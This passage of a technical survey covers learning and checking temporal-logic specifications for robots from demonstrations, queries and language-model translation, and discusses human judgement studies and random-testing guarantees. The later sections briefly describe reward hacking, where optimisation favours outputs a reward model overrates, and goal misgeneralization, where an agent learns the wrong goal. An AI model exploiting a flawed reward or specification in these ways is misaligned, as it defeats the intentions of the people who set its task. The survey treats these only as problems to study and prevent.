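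A person can judge "wc" only if they can see a robot drive through water, and the demonstration map may not have any. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes a tool called LtlTalk that designs a new map for each question. The user types an instruction and demonstrates it once in a grid with wet and dry tiles and coloured items. The tool generates up to five candidate formulas and looks for a short trace, in a simple world, that separates the two it ranks highest. The user then watches the robot and accepts or rejects what it does.

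For example, suppose the user asks for one red item from a certain tile and demonstrates this. The candidates include picking one red item, picking one item of any colour, picking every red item, and crossing water before picking every red item. LtlTalk first shows a world where the tile holds only a green triangle, which the robot picks up. The user rejects this, which eliminates picking one item of any colour. In the next world, the tile holds two red items, and the robot takes one of them without crossing water. The user accepts this, and only the correct formula remains.

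LtlTalk also assumes that people don't demonstrate more than they need to. If someone demonstrates "dc", the tool treats "d" as unacceptable, because otherwise the person would have stopped there. This gives it negative examples without asking any questions, but the examples can be wrong. If someone demonstrated "cdc" in the tile world, the tool would treat "c" as a failure.

Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks, running each five times. It found the target formula in 38 of the 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions. Without the questions, its top-ranked candidate was correct in 15 runs. Without the assumption about unnecessary steps, LtlTalk succeeded in 16.

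The target was among the initial candidates in 38 runs, so the questions apparently identified it whenever it was there. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit, and no choice of question could have prevented those failures. The evaluation included no user study, so it did not measure how often people would misjudge the animations.

### Asking which of two trajectories is better

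Some people may find it easier to compare two trajectories than to decide whether one is acceptable. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, combine both kinds of question. To learn about acceptability from comparisons, they assume that

x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

where x ⪯ y means that the person likes y at least as much as x, and φ is 1 for acceptable traces and 0 for the rest. In other words, the person never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one, or ranks the two equally. If they prefer x to y, the learner can therefore eliminate every candidate that accepts y and rejects x.

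One comparison can settle the choice between two candidates if each accepts a trace that the other rejects. Suppose candidate E requires the robot to charge and follow the drying rule but allows lava. A accepts "wc" and rejects "lc", while E does the opposite. The learner eliminates E if the person prefers "wc", A if they prefer "lc", and both if they rank the two equally. Both candidates remain only if the person answers "I can't compare them".

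Both traces are unacceptable in the intended task. A person who considers lava worse would prefer "wc". This preference correctly eliminates E but leaves A, which is also wrong.

Comparisons are less useful when one candidate accepts everything the other accepts, as A does with the intended task. A person who wants the intended task will prefer "c" to "wc", but that preference is consistent with both candidates. Comparing "wc" with "lc" eliminates A only if the person does not prefer "wc". A membership query about "wc" would distinguish the two candidates immediately.

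Shah and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation, using a version of the tile task in which the robot already knew the lava and charger rules and had to learn the drying rule. As they increased the effort assigned to each membership query, the learner asked fewer of them and replaced each with an average of 2.03 comparisons. For tasks defined by thresholds, such as a car's maximum travel time and minimum distance from other cars, the average was 2.4. Comparisons are therefore worthwhile only if a person can make two or more of them with the effort it takes to answer one membership query.

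The number of comparisons the learner used for each membership query it avoided varied much more across seven standard test languages, from about 1.3 to 12 when a membership query had eight times the weight of a comparison. On two of the seven languages, the weighted total was higher than with membership queries alone, so the learner did not always choose well between the two kinds of query. It still needed equivalence queries, which the simulation answered using the true DFA.

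Comparisons make some mistakes easy to detect. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, at least one answer must be wrong. The program can find the conflicting answers and either discard them or ask the person to correct them.

Other mistakes produce no conflict. Someone comparing "wc" with "wdc" might prefer "wc" because it is quicker, and that answer would eliminate the intended task. The engineer should therefore make clear that the question is about how well the robot does the task, not how quickly.

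### Letting a language model judge the differences

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use distinguishing traces to translate written requirements into LTLf, with a language model in place of the person. Four generators, made from two models at two levels of randomness, each write a formula. For each formula Sᵢ, a program builds two difference automata:

Uᵢ = L(Sᵢ) \ ⋃ L(Sⱼ) and Vᵢ = ⋃ L(Sⱼ) \ L(Sᵢ),

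where the unions cover all the other formulas. Uᵢ contains the traces that only Sᵢ accepts, and Vᵢ contains those that Sᵢ rejects but at least one other formula accepts.

The program takes up to five traces from each automaton, choosing a set that covers as many of the automaton's transitions as possible rather than simply the shortest traces. A language model then judges whether the requirement allows each trace, and each generator uses the verdicts to rewrite its formula. The process repeats until the formulas agree, or until at least three need few corrections and the most central of them is close to another.

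Suppose three generators translate the tile task. The first produces A, the second produces "never charge after water" along with the other two rules, and the third produces the intended task. Only A accepts "wc", so when the judge answers "no", the first generator has to revise its formula to exclude that trajectory. Only the second formula rejects "wdc", so when the judge answers "yes", the second generator has to revise its formula to allow it. The third formula needs no changes.

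Saha and colleagues tested NeuroSTAR on two sets of instructions, after removing those with ambiguous timing. It produced a correct formula for 96.4% and 100% of the instructions, compared with 88.1% and 81.6% for AdaRule, the previous best method. However, the same generator models achieved 93.4% and 97.4% with ordinary prompts and five examples, so comparing traces added only about three points.

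Distinguishing traces may be most useful for the ambiguous instructions, if a person is available to judge the traces. For example, an instruction to go first to one room and then to another leaves unclear whether the robot may pass through the second room before reaching the first. A language model cannot determine this from the instruction, but the person who gave it could watch a robot take such a path and say whether it is acceptable.

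The researchers also applied NeuroSTAR to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. It arrived at a formula for 107 sections, but one of the formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, a program picked a shortest trace that the formula rejects. Two of the researchers then judged whether the trace broke the law, and a third judged it if they disagreed. The trace broke the law in 89 cases (84%).

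This is a necessary condition for correctness, but it detects only formulas that are too strict. A formula that accepts everything the law allows will pass, however much illegal behaviour it also accepts, because every trace it rejects is illegal. Candidate A would pass the same check for the tile task despite having no drying rule. To catch formulas that are too permissive, the researchers would also have to judge traces the formulas accept.

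### Errors that every candidate shares

A difference automaton accepts only traces on which the candidates disagree. If all four generators omit the drying rule, they all accept "wc", so the judge never receives it. NeuroSTAR stops as soon as its formulas are equivalent. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all the generators can make the same mistake, but found that when the generators agreed, they were much more likely to be right than wrong.

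Such agreement was common on the standard tests. In one set of realistic robot instructions, all four generators produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of instructions, leaving nothing to compare. This helps explain why NeuroSTAR improved so little on ordinary prompts. For the driving laws, all four generators agreed on only 25%.

How far to trust agreement between repeated translations depends on the model and the kind of formula. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) translated instructions repeatedly with the same model and used disagreement to predict which translations were wrong. The probability that a wrong translation showed more disagreement than a correct one was 0.655 for GPT-5.2 writing STL and 0.867 for a fine-tuned LLaMA model writing formulas about spatial relationships, compared with 0.5 by chance.

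Wang and colleagues combine this disagreement check with a second one. A language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. This can catch an error that every translation shares. If all the formulas omit the drying rule, the English version will too, and the comparison may reveal the omission. The two checks were about equally accurate alone, and they did better together because they miss different errors.

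Another remedy is to add candidates that no model proposed, such as variants of the agreed formula with one requirement added, removed or reordered. Roy and Huang list every formula up to the size limit, so the candidates can share an error only if the correct formula is too large or needs a predicate that the learner does not have.

### Trajectories close to a threshold

STL formulas contain numbers, such as how close a robot must come to a charger, and a learner may get the rule right but the number slightly wrong. Trajectories with robustness near zero are good for testing this, because they only just satisfy or violate the learned formula. If the learned limit is 0.5 metres and the person wants 0.4, a robot that stops 0.45 metres away reveals the mistake, while one that stops 0.1 metres away doesn't because it satisfies both limits.

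The learner can also use robustness to choose between two STL candidates φ₁ and φ₂. It runs the falsification search with φ₂ in place of the stated property, looking for a signal that satisfies φ₁ and violates φ₂ by as wide a margin as possible, then repeats the search with the candidates swapped. Suppose φ₁ allows the robot to stop up to 0.7 metres from the charger and φ₂ allows only 0.3 metres. For a robot that stops x metres away, the two margins are 0.7 − x and x − 0.3, so the best choice is x = 0.5, with a margin of 0.2 on each side. If the true limit is between 0.3 and 0.7, asking whether this stop is acceptable halves the range. Three more such questions would narrow it to 2.5 centimetres.

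At that point, the person may not be able to tell an acceptable trajectory from an unacceptable one. The engineer should therefore stop when the remaining range no longer matters for the task.

Showing trajectories with low robustness is a poor way to find rules missing from the learned formula. If the formula covers only the distance to the charger, a robot that drives through water and stops right beside the charger satisfies it by a wide margin. A learner that shows only borderline cases would not choose this trajectory, so it also needs candidate formulas with different rules.

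### Explaining a learned reward

With a numeric reward, the learner can look for a pair of trajectories that two candidate rewards rank in opposite orders. On the map without the nearby charger, the shortcut "lc" ranks above the safe route "dddc" when the lava penalty is 2. A penalty of 5 reverses the order, because "lc" then earns 1.9 and "dddc" earns 3.3. If a person prefers "dddc", the learner can rule out every penalty below about 3.6, including 2.

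A learned reward function may have no second candidate to compare it with, but trajectories can still show what it favours. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) does this with pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state, and gives the average reward per step for each. The original trajectory comes from a policy trained on the learned reward, and the other is a counterfactual in which the agent acts differently. For example, if a car that swerves scores 2 and one that drives straight scores 4, a person might infer that the reward function penalises swerving.

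Wehner and colleagues score possible pairs on six criteria:

- The two rewards differ widely.
- The trajectories are otherwise similar.
- The pair adds something to those already shown.
- The trajectories diverge at a point where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- The counterfactual is something that a policy trained on the reward might plausibly do.
- Both trajectories are short.

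One of their algorithms searches for the highest-scoring pair with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A faster algorithm makes the agent deviate from its original path up to three times and then has it follow the policy.

To test the explanations, Wehner and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They then trained a neural network, as a stand-in for a person, on 800 explanations and asked it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Tree search produced the most informative explanations and random pairs produced the least informative, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60.

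The experiment used one reward function in one environment and involved no people. A person would not look at 800 explanations, but might learn more from each one than the network did.

A large difference in reward was the most useful criterion for the network, but it could hide the kind of fault that matters most in the tile example. The tile reward gives "dc" and "wc" the same score, so a person comparing them could see that the reward ignores the drying rule. A program that looks for large differences would tend to choose "dc" and "lc" instead, which shows only that lava carries a penalty. The engineer should therefore also show pairs that visibly differ but receive nearly the same reward.

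More recent work applies counterfactuals to the reward models used to train language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model prefers one answer to another. It tests each explanation with counterfactual changes and uses the reward model's response to improve the explainer. The explanations revealed possible biases in the reward models. Correcting for these made the models harder to exploit while largely preserving their general accuracy.

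## How well people judge specifications and trajectories

The repairs described so far depend on someone giving correct answers, and few of the experiments tested whether people do. Roy and Huang simulated their teacher, for example, and one of the CEDAR paper's authors supplied all of its human corrections.

Other researchers have tested people directly on three tasks: reading a specification and deciding whether it describes the right behaviour, inventing a trajectory that exposes a fault, and judging a trajectory chosen by someone else. People are poor at the first two. Query loops only require people to judge trajectories, and there is less evidence on how well they do this, but it is somewhat more encouraging.

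### Reading a specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults a map of a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the blue team. To win, a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into any red robots, which never moved. Participants chose between three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
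- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses.

This is an inclusion check done by hand. Each participant judged 30 specifications, chosen at random from 60, and earned more for correct answers.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. But answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

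Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for specifications that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the tile example, someone might read candidate A, think of "dc" and approve it without considering "wc".

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An engineer therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which answers need a second look.

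Each participant saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although none had more than 49 symbols.

These results matter because researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can understand it. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Siu and colleagues also note that such claims often appear in titles, and cite Camacho and McIlraith's paper on learning "interpretable models" in LTLf as an example.

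### Inventing a counterexample

If people approve a specification after thinking of one good plan, working through more examples might help them. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people and a similar game. The blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, with "valid" and "invalid" as the only possible answers.

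A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". To answer "valid", two other groups first had to draw three trajectories on the map that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they first had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
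|---|---|---|---|
| No trajectories | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The table leaves out four participants who thought aloud, and the scores and times exclude those who gave up. Drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of drawing trajectories with feedback runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate improvement.

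The overall score of 65% is higher than the 45% in the earlier study partly because participants had fewer answers to choose from. If people guess evenly when they don't know, 45% with three options means that they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options means that they knew 30%. These figures are rough because the earlier participants clearly did not guess evenly.

The trajectories help explain the mistakes. In the group without feedback, 34% of trajectories violated the specification. When the specification was valid, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to come with a violating trajectory. This is largely due to the rules. No losing trajectory can satisfy a valid specification, so anyone who wrongly answered "invalid" had no suitable trajectory to draw.

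On invalid specifications, the pattern reversed, and wrong answers were more likely to come with trajectories that satisfied the specification. The wrong answer here was "valid", and the trajectories supporting it were supposed to be wins. Participants whose trajectories satisfied the specification understood it well enough to produce behaviour it allowed, but they had built examples that confirmed their answer. They needed one losing trajectory that satisfied the specification to show it was invalid, because no number of winning trajectories could prove it valid.

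The same pattern implies that some people who correctly answered "invalid" did not find a counterexample, because the specification already ruled out the losing trajectory they drew. This would matter in a repair loop because the learner needs the trajectory as well as the verdict. For example, if someone rightly suspects that candidate A is wrong but submits "lc" as proof, the learner has nothing to correct because candidate A already rejects "lc".

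One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. A model checker searches in much the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or testing people whose jobs already involve finding them, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

### Judging a trajectory against a written rule

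In a query loop, a program finds the trajectory and the person only judges it. The closest thing to an error rate for this judgment comes from Greenman and colleagues, whose work on writing LTL formulas appeared earlier. They also showed people a formula with a short trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. In a third task, people translated formulas into English.

| Share of answers with errors | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
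|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a trace against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Judging a trace was the easiest of the three tasks for every group. The figures in the first row include only errors that Greenman and colleagues could match to a specific misconception, so the true error rates may be higher. The figures come from 513, 116 and 99 answers, respectively. Each trace was also very short, with four steps followed by a fifth that repeated forever.

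Of the 82 errors, 40 came from misreading "until" as "weak until". In 2021, the traces appeared as rows of letters, which visibly confused 13 of the 57 students. The later rounds used pictures.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people had more trouble recognising a trace that violated the formula than one that satisfied it. In one of the three groups, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the trace violated the formula. If people make the same mistake in a query loop, they will accept trajectories they should reject, and the learned specification will be too permissive.

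Some people find it hard to judge examples against rules even when the rules are in plain English. Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) recruited 320 experienced crowd workers for *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* and had them solve "logic puzzles" about an address book or a grade book. The workers received one rule at a time and sorted examples into those that obeyed all the rules so far and those that didn't. Most of the bad examples broke only the newest rule, so they looked nearly right.

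Danas and colleagues let every worker continue to the next stage, but reported that stage's results only for workers who had scored at least 55% on the address book or 70% on the grade book. About 40% of workers scored below the cutoff in each case, although random guessing would score about 50%. Some may have been rushing to get paid, so a person who wants a working robot would probably do better. But query loops also rely on near misses, and a distinguishing trace may be harder to judge than an average one.

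Even modest error rates matter with Roy and Huang's learner, because a single wrong label permanently removes the correct formula from the version space. The learner needed about 16 answers on average when traces were unrestricted. If errors are independent, the chance that all 16 are correct is 57% at the researchers' error rate and 12% at the 2021 students' rate.

An engineer could ask three people about each trace and go with the majority. At the students' error rate, this would raise the chance of getting all 16 labels right from 12% to about 50%, again assuming independent errors. The real improvement would probably be smaller because people share misconceptions, as the mistakes about "until" show.

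### Judging a trajectory against one's own wishes

Someone who knows what they want a robot to do can watch it and say whether they are happy with the result, without understanding the logical operator "until". This should remove the errors that come from misreading a formula, but the remaining errors are hard to measure because there is no independent record of the correct answers. Researchers can check whether people contradict themselves or change their minds, but neither check shows which answer was right.

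People often change their minds. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot in a simulated industrial facility by drawing roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map. Each person created an average of 21 rules. A program then showed them pairs of paths for up to 20 rounds. The first path for each delivery followed all of their rules, and the alternatives might break some. The screen showed the duration of both paths and listed the rules each one broke.

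All but one participant accepted at least one alternative. On average, they chose the alternative in 44% of rounds and abandoned the original path for 62% of the deliveries they saw. People who had written more rules were more willing to switch. Deliveries took an average of 1.81 times as long under the original rules as with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the revisions.

These choices were probably not mistakes. People have trouble foreseeing how much time a rule will add, and many relaxed their rules once they saw the effect. Someone who has banned water from the tile task might similarly accept "wdc" after learning that the dry route takes ten minutes longer. When a label conflicts with a stated property, the property may therefore need to change.

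However, the setting may have encouraged people to relax their rules, because the screen showed the time saved and the pedestrians that some of the rules protected were imaginary. The engineer should keep mandatory safety rules out of this kind of comparison, because otherwise a few seconds saved could count as evidence against them.

Labels can also differ when nobody has made a mistake, especially if the person judging the trajectory did not give the instruction. In two standard sets of robot instructions, Saha and colleagues found 60 cases (31% of the total) where a strict reading of words like "first" led to a different formula from a loose reading. Two careful judges could disagree about the same trajectory in these cases. The existing labels consistently followed the loose reading, but Saha and colleagues argue that the strict one is more natural.

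Comparisons between trajectories have the same measurement problem. Wilde and colleagues reported how often people revised their rules, which does not give an error rate for preferences. It remains unclear whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare two trajectories than when they accept or reject one.

An engineer can estimate part of the error rate by repeating some questions later in the session. If slips are independent, the formula behind CAPAL's comparisons gives a slip rate of about 5% for a person who contradicts themselves on 10% of repeated questions. This estimate does not count errors the person makes both times, such as failing to notice a shallow puddle in the animation.

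### Which examples help people

People may also have to learn something from an example, such as how to repair a rule or what a specification allows. Several studies have tested this using model finders, programs that generate examples satisfying a set of rules or counterexamples to a claim about those rules.

Many researchers have assumed that the smallest counterexample is the most helpful because it contains nothing irrelevant. Danas and colleagues tested this on students who had modelled a simple method for freeing computer memory. The method fails when pieces of memory refer to one another in a loop, so the students had to add a rule that banned loops of any length. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples and another saw only the largest.

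Both groups found this frustrating. Of the 35 students who saw the smallest counterexamples, 28 went back to the tool's ordinary output. Only three of the remaining seven wrote a correct rule, and another three banned only the shortest kind of loop, in which a piece of memory refers to itself. Of the 25 students who saw the largest counterexamples, 10 stopped using them, and only two of the other 15 wrote a correct rule. So many students stopped using the counterexamples that the two groups are hard to compare, but neither kind worked well.

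The narrow repairs resemble a mistake described earlier, in which an engineer sees only "lc" and bans lava before the charger but not after it. Breadth-first search always returns a shortest counterexample, so it may encourage this mistake. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports that minimal counterexamples helped crowd workers in some cases and hindered them in others. The risk is smaller in a query loop because the person only labels the trace and the learner works out the repair.

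Highlighting the rules responsible for a result had mixed effects too. Danas and colleagues compared highlighting an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of rules that together make a situation impossible, with highlighting provenance, which is the rules that explain one particular example. Crowd workers had to say which rule forbade a given situation. With provenance, 54% were right about the address book and 73% about the grade book, compared with 18% and 43% with the core. For the address book, 46% of workers shown provenance chose the wrong rule even though only one rule was highlighted. Students repairing a more complicated set of rules did slightly better with the core, as 79% chose the right repair, compared with 66% with provenance.

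Examples of forbidden behaviour seem more useful. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recruited 848 people to work out hidden rules from examples. Some saw only examples that obeyed the rules, while others also saw examples that each broke exactly one rule and were labelled invalid. Everyone then sorted eight new examples into valid and invalid.

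Dyer and colleagues report that the invalid examples helped. How well people sorted the new examples differed significantly between display formats for the two simpler sets of rules, but not for the most complex one. When participants had to pick the real rules from a list, their performance did not differ significantly between formats for any of the three sets. Showing several valid examples side by side had no clear effect.

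An engineer could therefore explain a learned specification by showing traces that it rejects as well as traces that it accepts. For the intended tile task, showing "wdc" next to "wc" makes clear what the dryer is for. But this may help less as specifications grow. Seven students who thought aloud while exploring a larger set of rules often struggled because they first had to guess which rule to test.

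People can also choose the examples themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request video clips of an agent's behavior, such as a car starting in one lane behind another vehicle and ending in a different lane. Users select the conditions for a clip from menus. The system turns these into an LTLf formula and uses an automaton to find matching clips in a library of recorded runs.

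In a test with participants who knew something about AI, querying a library of recorded clips helped them identify an agent's faulty behaviour better than a fixed selection of clips did. Amitai and colleagues also saw participants form theories about the agent and test them with further queries. But participants still had to think of what to ask for, and the library contained only things the agent had already done. A learned specification may allow behaviour that appears in no recording.

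### Showing people edge cases automatically

Hurley and colleagues propose having a program choose the trajectories. It would look for edge cases, in which the robot satisfies the specification but does something the person doesn't want. They suggest generating a varied set of trajectories with low robustness, which only just satisfy the specification.

A search in December 2026 found no published study that tested this proposal on people. Among the closest work, ASQ-IT's users chose their own clips, and LtlTalk, which chooses the behaviour it shows, was evaluated without a user study. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a review, describes a survey in which 21 experts rated how unusual and relevant various driving scenarios were. The survey tested whether experts agree that a case is unusual, but not whether seeing it helps them find a fault in a specification.

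Hurley and colleagues' game would suit the experiment. A new group could judge the same specifications after watching trajectories selected by a program. The researchers would have to hide the rules for winning from the program, because a program with access to them could search for a losing trajectory directly and would not need a person. Hiding the rules would also match practice, where nobody has fully written down the person's intentions.

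Catching an invalid specification would depend on whether the program selects a losing trajectory and whether the person notices the loss. If the selection included a losing trajectory for 80% of invalid specifications, and people noticed the loss 90% of the time, they would catch 72% of the invalid specifications. The experiment should measure the two rates separately, because if people miss losses that are on the screen, a clearer animation might help but a better search would not.

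Low robustness is also a poor guide to missing rules, as with the robot that drove through water but stopped right beside the charger. The experiment should therefore include specifications with missing rules as well as ones with slightly wrong numbers.

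## What it means when no counterexample is found

When a check finds no counterexample, the program may have proved that none exists, it may have stopped searching too soon, or random tests may have missed one. An engineer who sees only the message "no counterexample found" can't tell which of these happened.

### Complete and incomplete searches

If a program searches every reachable state of a finite product and finds no violation, then none exists. Candidate A passes the check for G ¬l in this way, so a longer trace cannot overturn the result.

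A search with a length limit rules out counterexamples only up to that length, and in a realistic environment even the shortest counterexample can be long. Roy and Huang generated deliberately wrong requirements for tasks in their four test environments. Some of these requirements held on every feasible trace that completed the task. The rest failed only on traces of 14 to 26 observations, so a search limited to ten actions would have missed every failure. The engineer should therefore report the limit with the result, as in "no counterexample within ten actions".

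Neither kind of search can compare a learned specification with the intended task, because only the person can say what that task accepts. Equivalence queries have the same problem, so engineers approximate them with random tests or a systematic test suite. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that even a complete suite may be too large to run, so engineers may run only a random sample of it. If the hypothesis agrees with the results of those sampled tests, that is evidence that it is right, but not proof.

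### The guarantee from random tests

Suppose the tests come from a fixed distribution over traces, and let ε be the probability that the learned specification and the person disagree on a trace drawn from it. One test agrees with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that P independent tests all agree is

(1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/δ) / P.

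If the true error is larger than this, the probability that all P tests agree is less than δ. After P agreeing tests, the engineer can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that the error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is roughly 3/P:

| Agreeing tests | Error is at most |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* contrasts it with exact identification, which L∗ achieves when someone answers its equivalence queries correctly.

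The specification must stay fixed during the tests. If a test fails and the learner produces a new hypothesis, the engineer has to start again with new tests, and each attempt gives another wrong hypothesis a chance to pass by luck. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) allows for this by requiring at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)

tests for the k-th hypothesis. The extra term halves the permitted risk each time, so the total risk stays below δ. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first hypothesis needs 74 tests and the fifth needs 130.

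The guarantee also assumes correct labels. Someone who mislabels 3% of traces, like the researchers who judged short traces in the last section, would label 60 traces correctly only about 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, even a perfect specification would fail because it would disagree with at least one wrong label.

### Wrong formulas that passed

Roy and Huang ran random tests on formulas they knew to be wrong. The formulas came from the shortcut version of their learner, which stopped after comparing too few rivals. This version returned 44 wrong formulas on free traces and 135 in environments.

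The tests on free traces averaged five steps, with every combination of events equally likely at each step. Thirty tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas, and 60 tests exposed all of them. The tests in environments were runs of about ten random actions. Sixty tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The 300 tests exposed all 15 wrong formulas in DoorKey, where an agent has to unlock a door, but only 6 of 105 in the office world and none of 15 in the taxi world.

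The tile example shows why free traces make this easier. Suppose a random trace is built one letter at a time, with each of the four letters equally likely, and stops with probability 1/5 after each letter. Candidate A and the intended task then disagree on about 5.7% of traces, so 60 tests would find at least one disagreement about 97% of the time.

In the environments, disagreements were much rarer. Roy and Huang used 20,000 further runs to estimate the error rate of each formula whose error went undetected, and the highest estimate was 0.2%. At that rate, the chance that 300 tests all miss the error is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. A 95% chance of detecting it would require about 1,500 tests. If all 135 formulas had been wrong on 0.2% of runs, 300 tests should have exposed about 61 of them. They exposed 21, so many of the errors were probably rarer than that.

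None of this contradicts the guarantee, which is only that a formula with an error above 5% is unlikely to pass 60 tests. It doesn't imply that a formula that passes is probably right. The shortcut learner also returned 185 correct formulas, all of which passed, so 132 of the 317 formulas that passed all 60 tests (42%) were wrong.

Directed questions were far more effective than random tests, since the full comparison with every rival never returned a wrong formula. But random tests don't depend on a list of candidates, so they can expose an error even if the right formula is too large for the learner to consider.

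### Why a rare disagreement can matter

An error of 0.2% sounds harmless, but it is the error on random behaviour, and a trained agent does not act at random.

Suppose the quickest route to a charger takes six moves and goes through a puddle, while the dry route takes ten. If only one six-move route exists, a robot that picks one of four directions at random follows it on average once in 4⁶ = 4,096 six-move runs. Candidate A therefore has an error of about 0.02% over runs of this length, and 300 tests would miss it 93% of the time. But a robot that looks for the quickest run A accepts will take the wet route every time.

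*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about the reward models used to train language models. A reward model can predict people's judgements accurately on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimisation concentrates on outputs that the reward model overrates. These include repetitive or overly long answers that people rate poorly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a reward function can produce a highly suboptimal policy even when correcting it on a few transitions would restore optimal performance.

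Whether a rare disagreement matters depends on what the agent is looking for. If the dry route were shorter than the wet one, a robot using A would never enter the puddle, and the missing rule would do no harm on that map. Traces that the specification wrongly rejects are usually less dangerous, because the agent avoids them and may just take longer to finish the task.

The sampling guarantee carries over to an agent only if the agent's runs are somewhat like the test runs. If no run is more than r times as likely under the agent as it was in the tests, the agent's error is at most r times the tested error. In the puddle example r is 4,096, so a 1% bound from 300 tests gives no useful bound on the robot's error.

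### Agreement in one environment

Some disagreements have a probability of exactly zero because the environment makes them impossible. Roy and Huang call two specifications equivalent relative to an environment E if

L(E) ∩ (L(S₁) △ L(S₂)) = ∅,

where L(E) is the set of feasible traces. In their taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are equivalent in this sense, since delivery requires a pickup. Even their complete search guarantees only a formula that is equivalent to the target relative to the environment.

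This is harmless until the environment changes. If a second taxi could deliver the passenger, an agent that had learned "deliver the passenger" could simply wait. The same thing can happen in the tile example:

| Map | Candidate A and the intended task |
|---|---|
| No water | Agree on every run |
| Water, but every way out crosses a dryer | Agree on every run |
| The second map with a new door from the water to a charger | Disagree on "wc" |

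On the first two maps, neither an exhaustive search nor any number of questions could distinguish the two specifications. Adding the new door makes specification A wrong, even though A itself hasn't changed.

If candidate specifications agree in one environment, they will also agree in a new one that only removes possible runs, because the comparison already covered every run that remains. They can disagree if the new environment adds runs. The engineer should therefore compare candidates on the most permissive map the robot might face, and repeat the comparison whenever a change, such as a new door, allows new runs.

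It also helps to keep formulas that the learner discards because they agree with the hypothesis on every feasible trace. Some are the hypothesis written differently, but others may differ from it on another map. If the engineer saves those, the learner can compare them again after the map changes, using the labels it already has.

### Varying the environment

An engineer can also test on many maps. If a random generator produces them, the sampling arithmetic applies to maps as well as runs. Suppose only 1% of generated maps have a wet route to a charger. The engineer would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of getting at least one with such a route, and a test on that map would still have to take the wet route.

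Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common such maps must be for an agent to learn the right goal. In one test, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" worked almost as well as "go to the cheese". When trained on randomly sampled mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about 1% in a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and about 10% in a third, which involved keys and chests.

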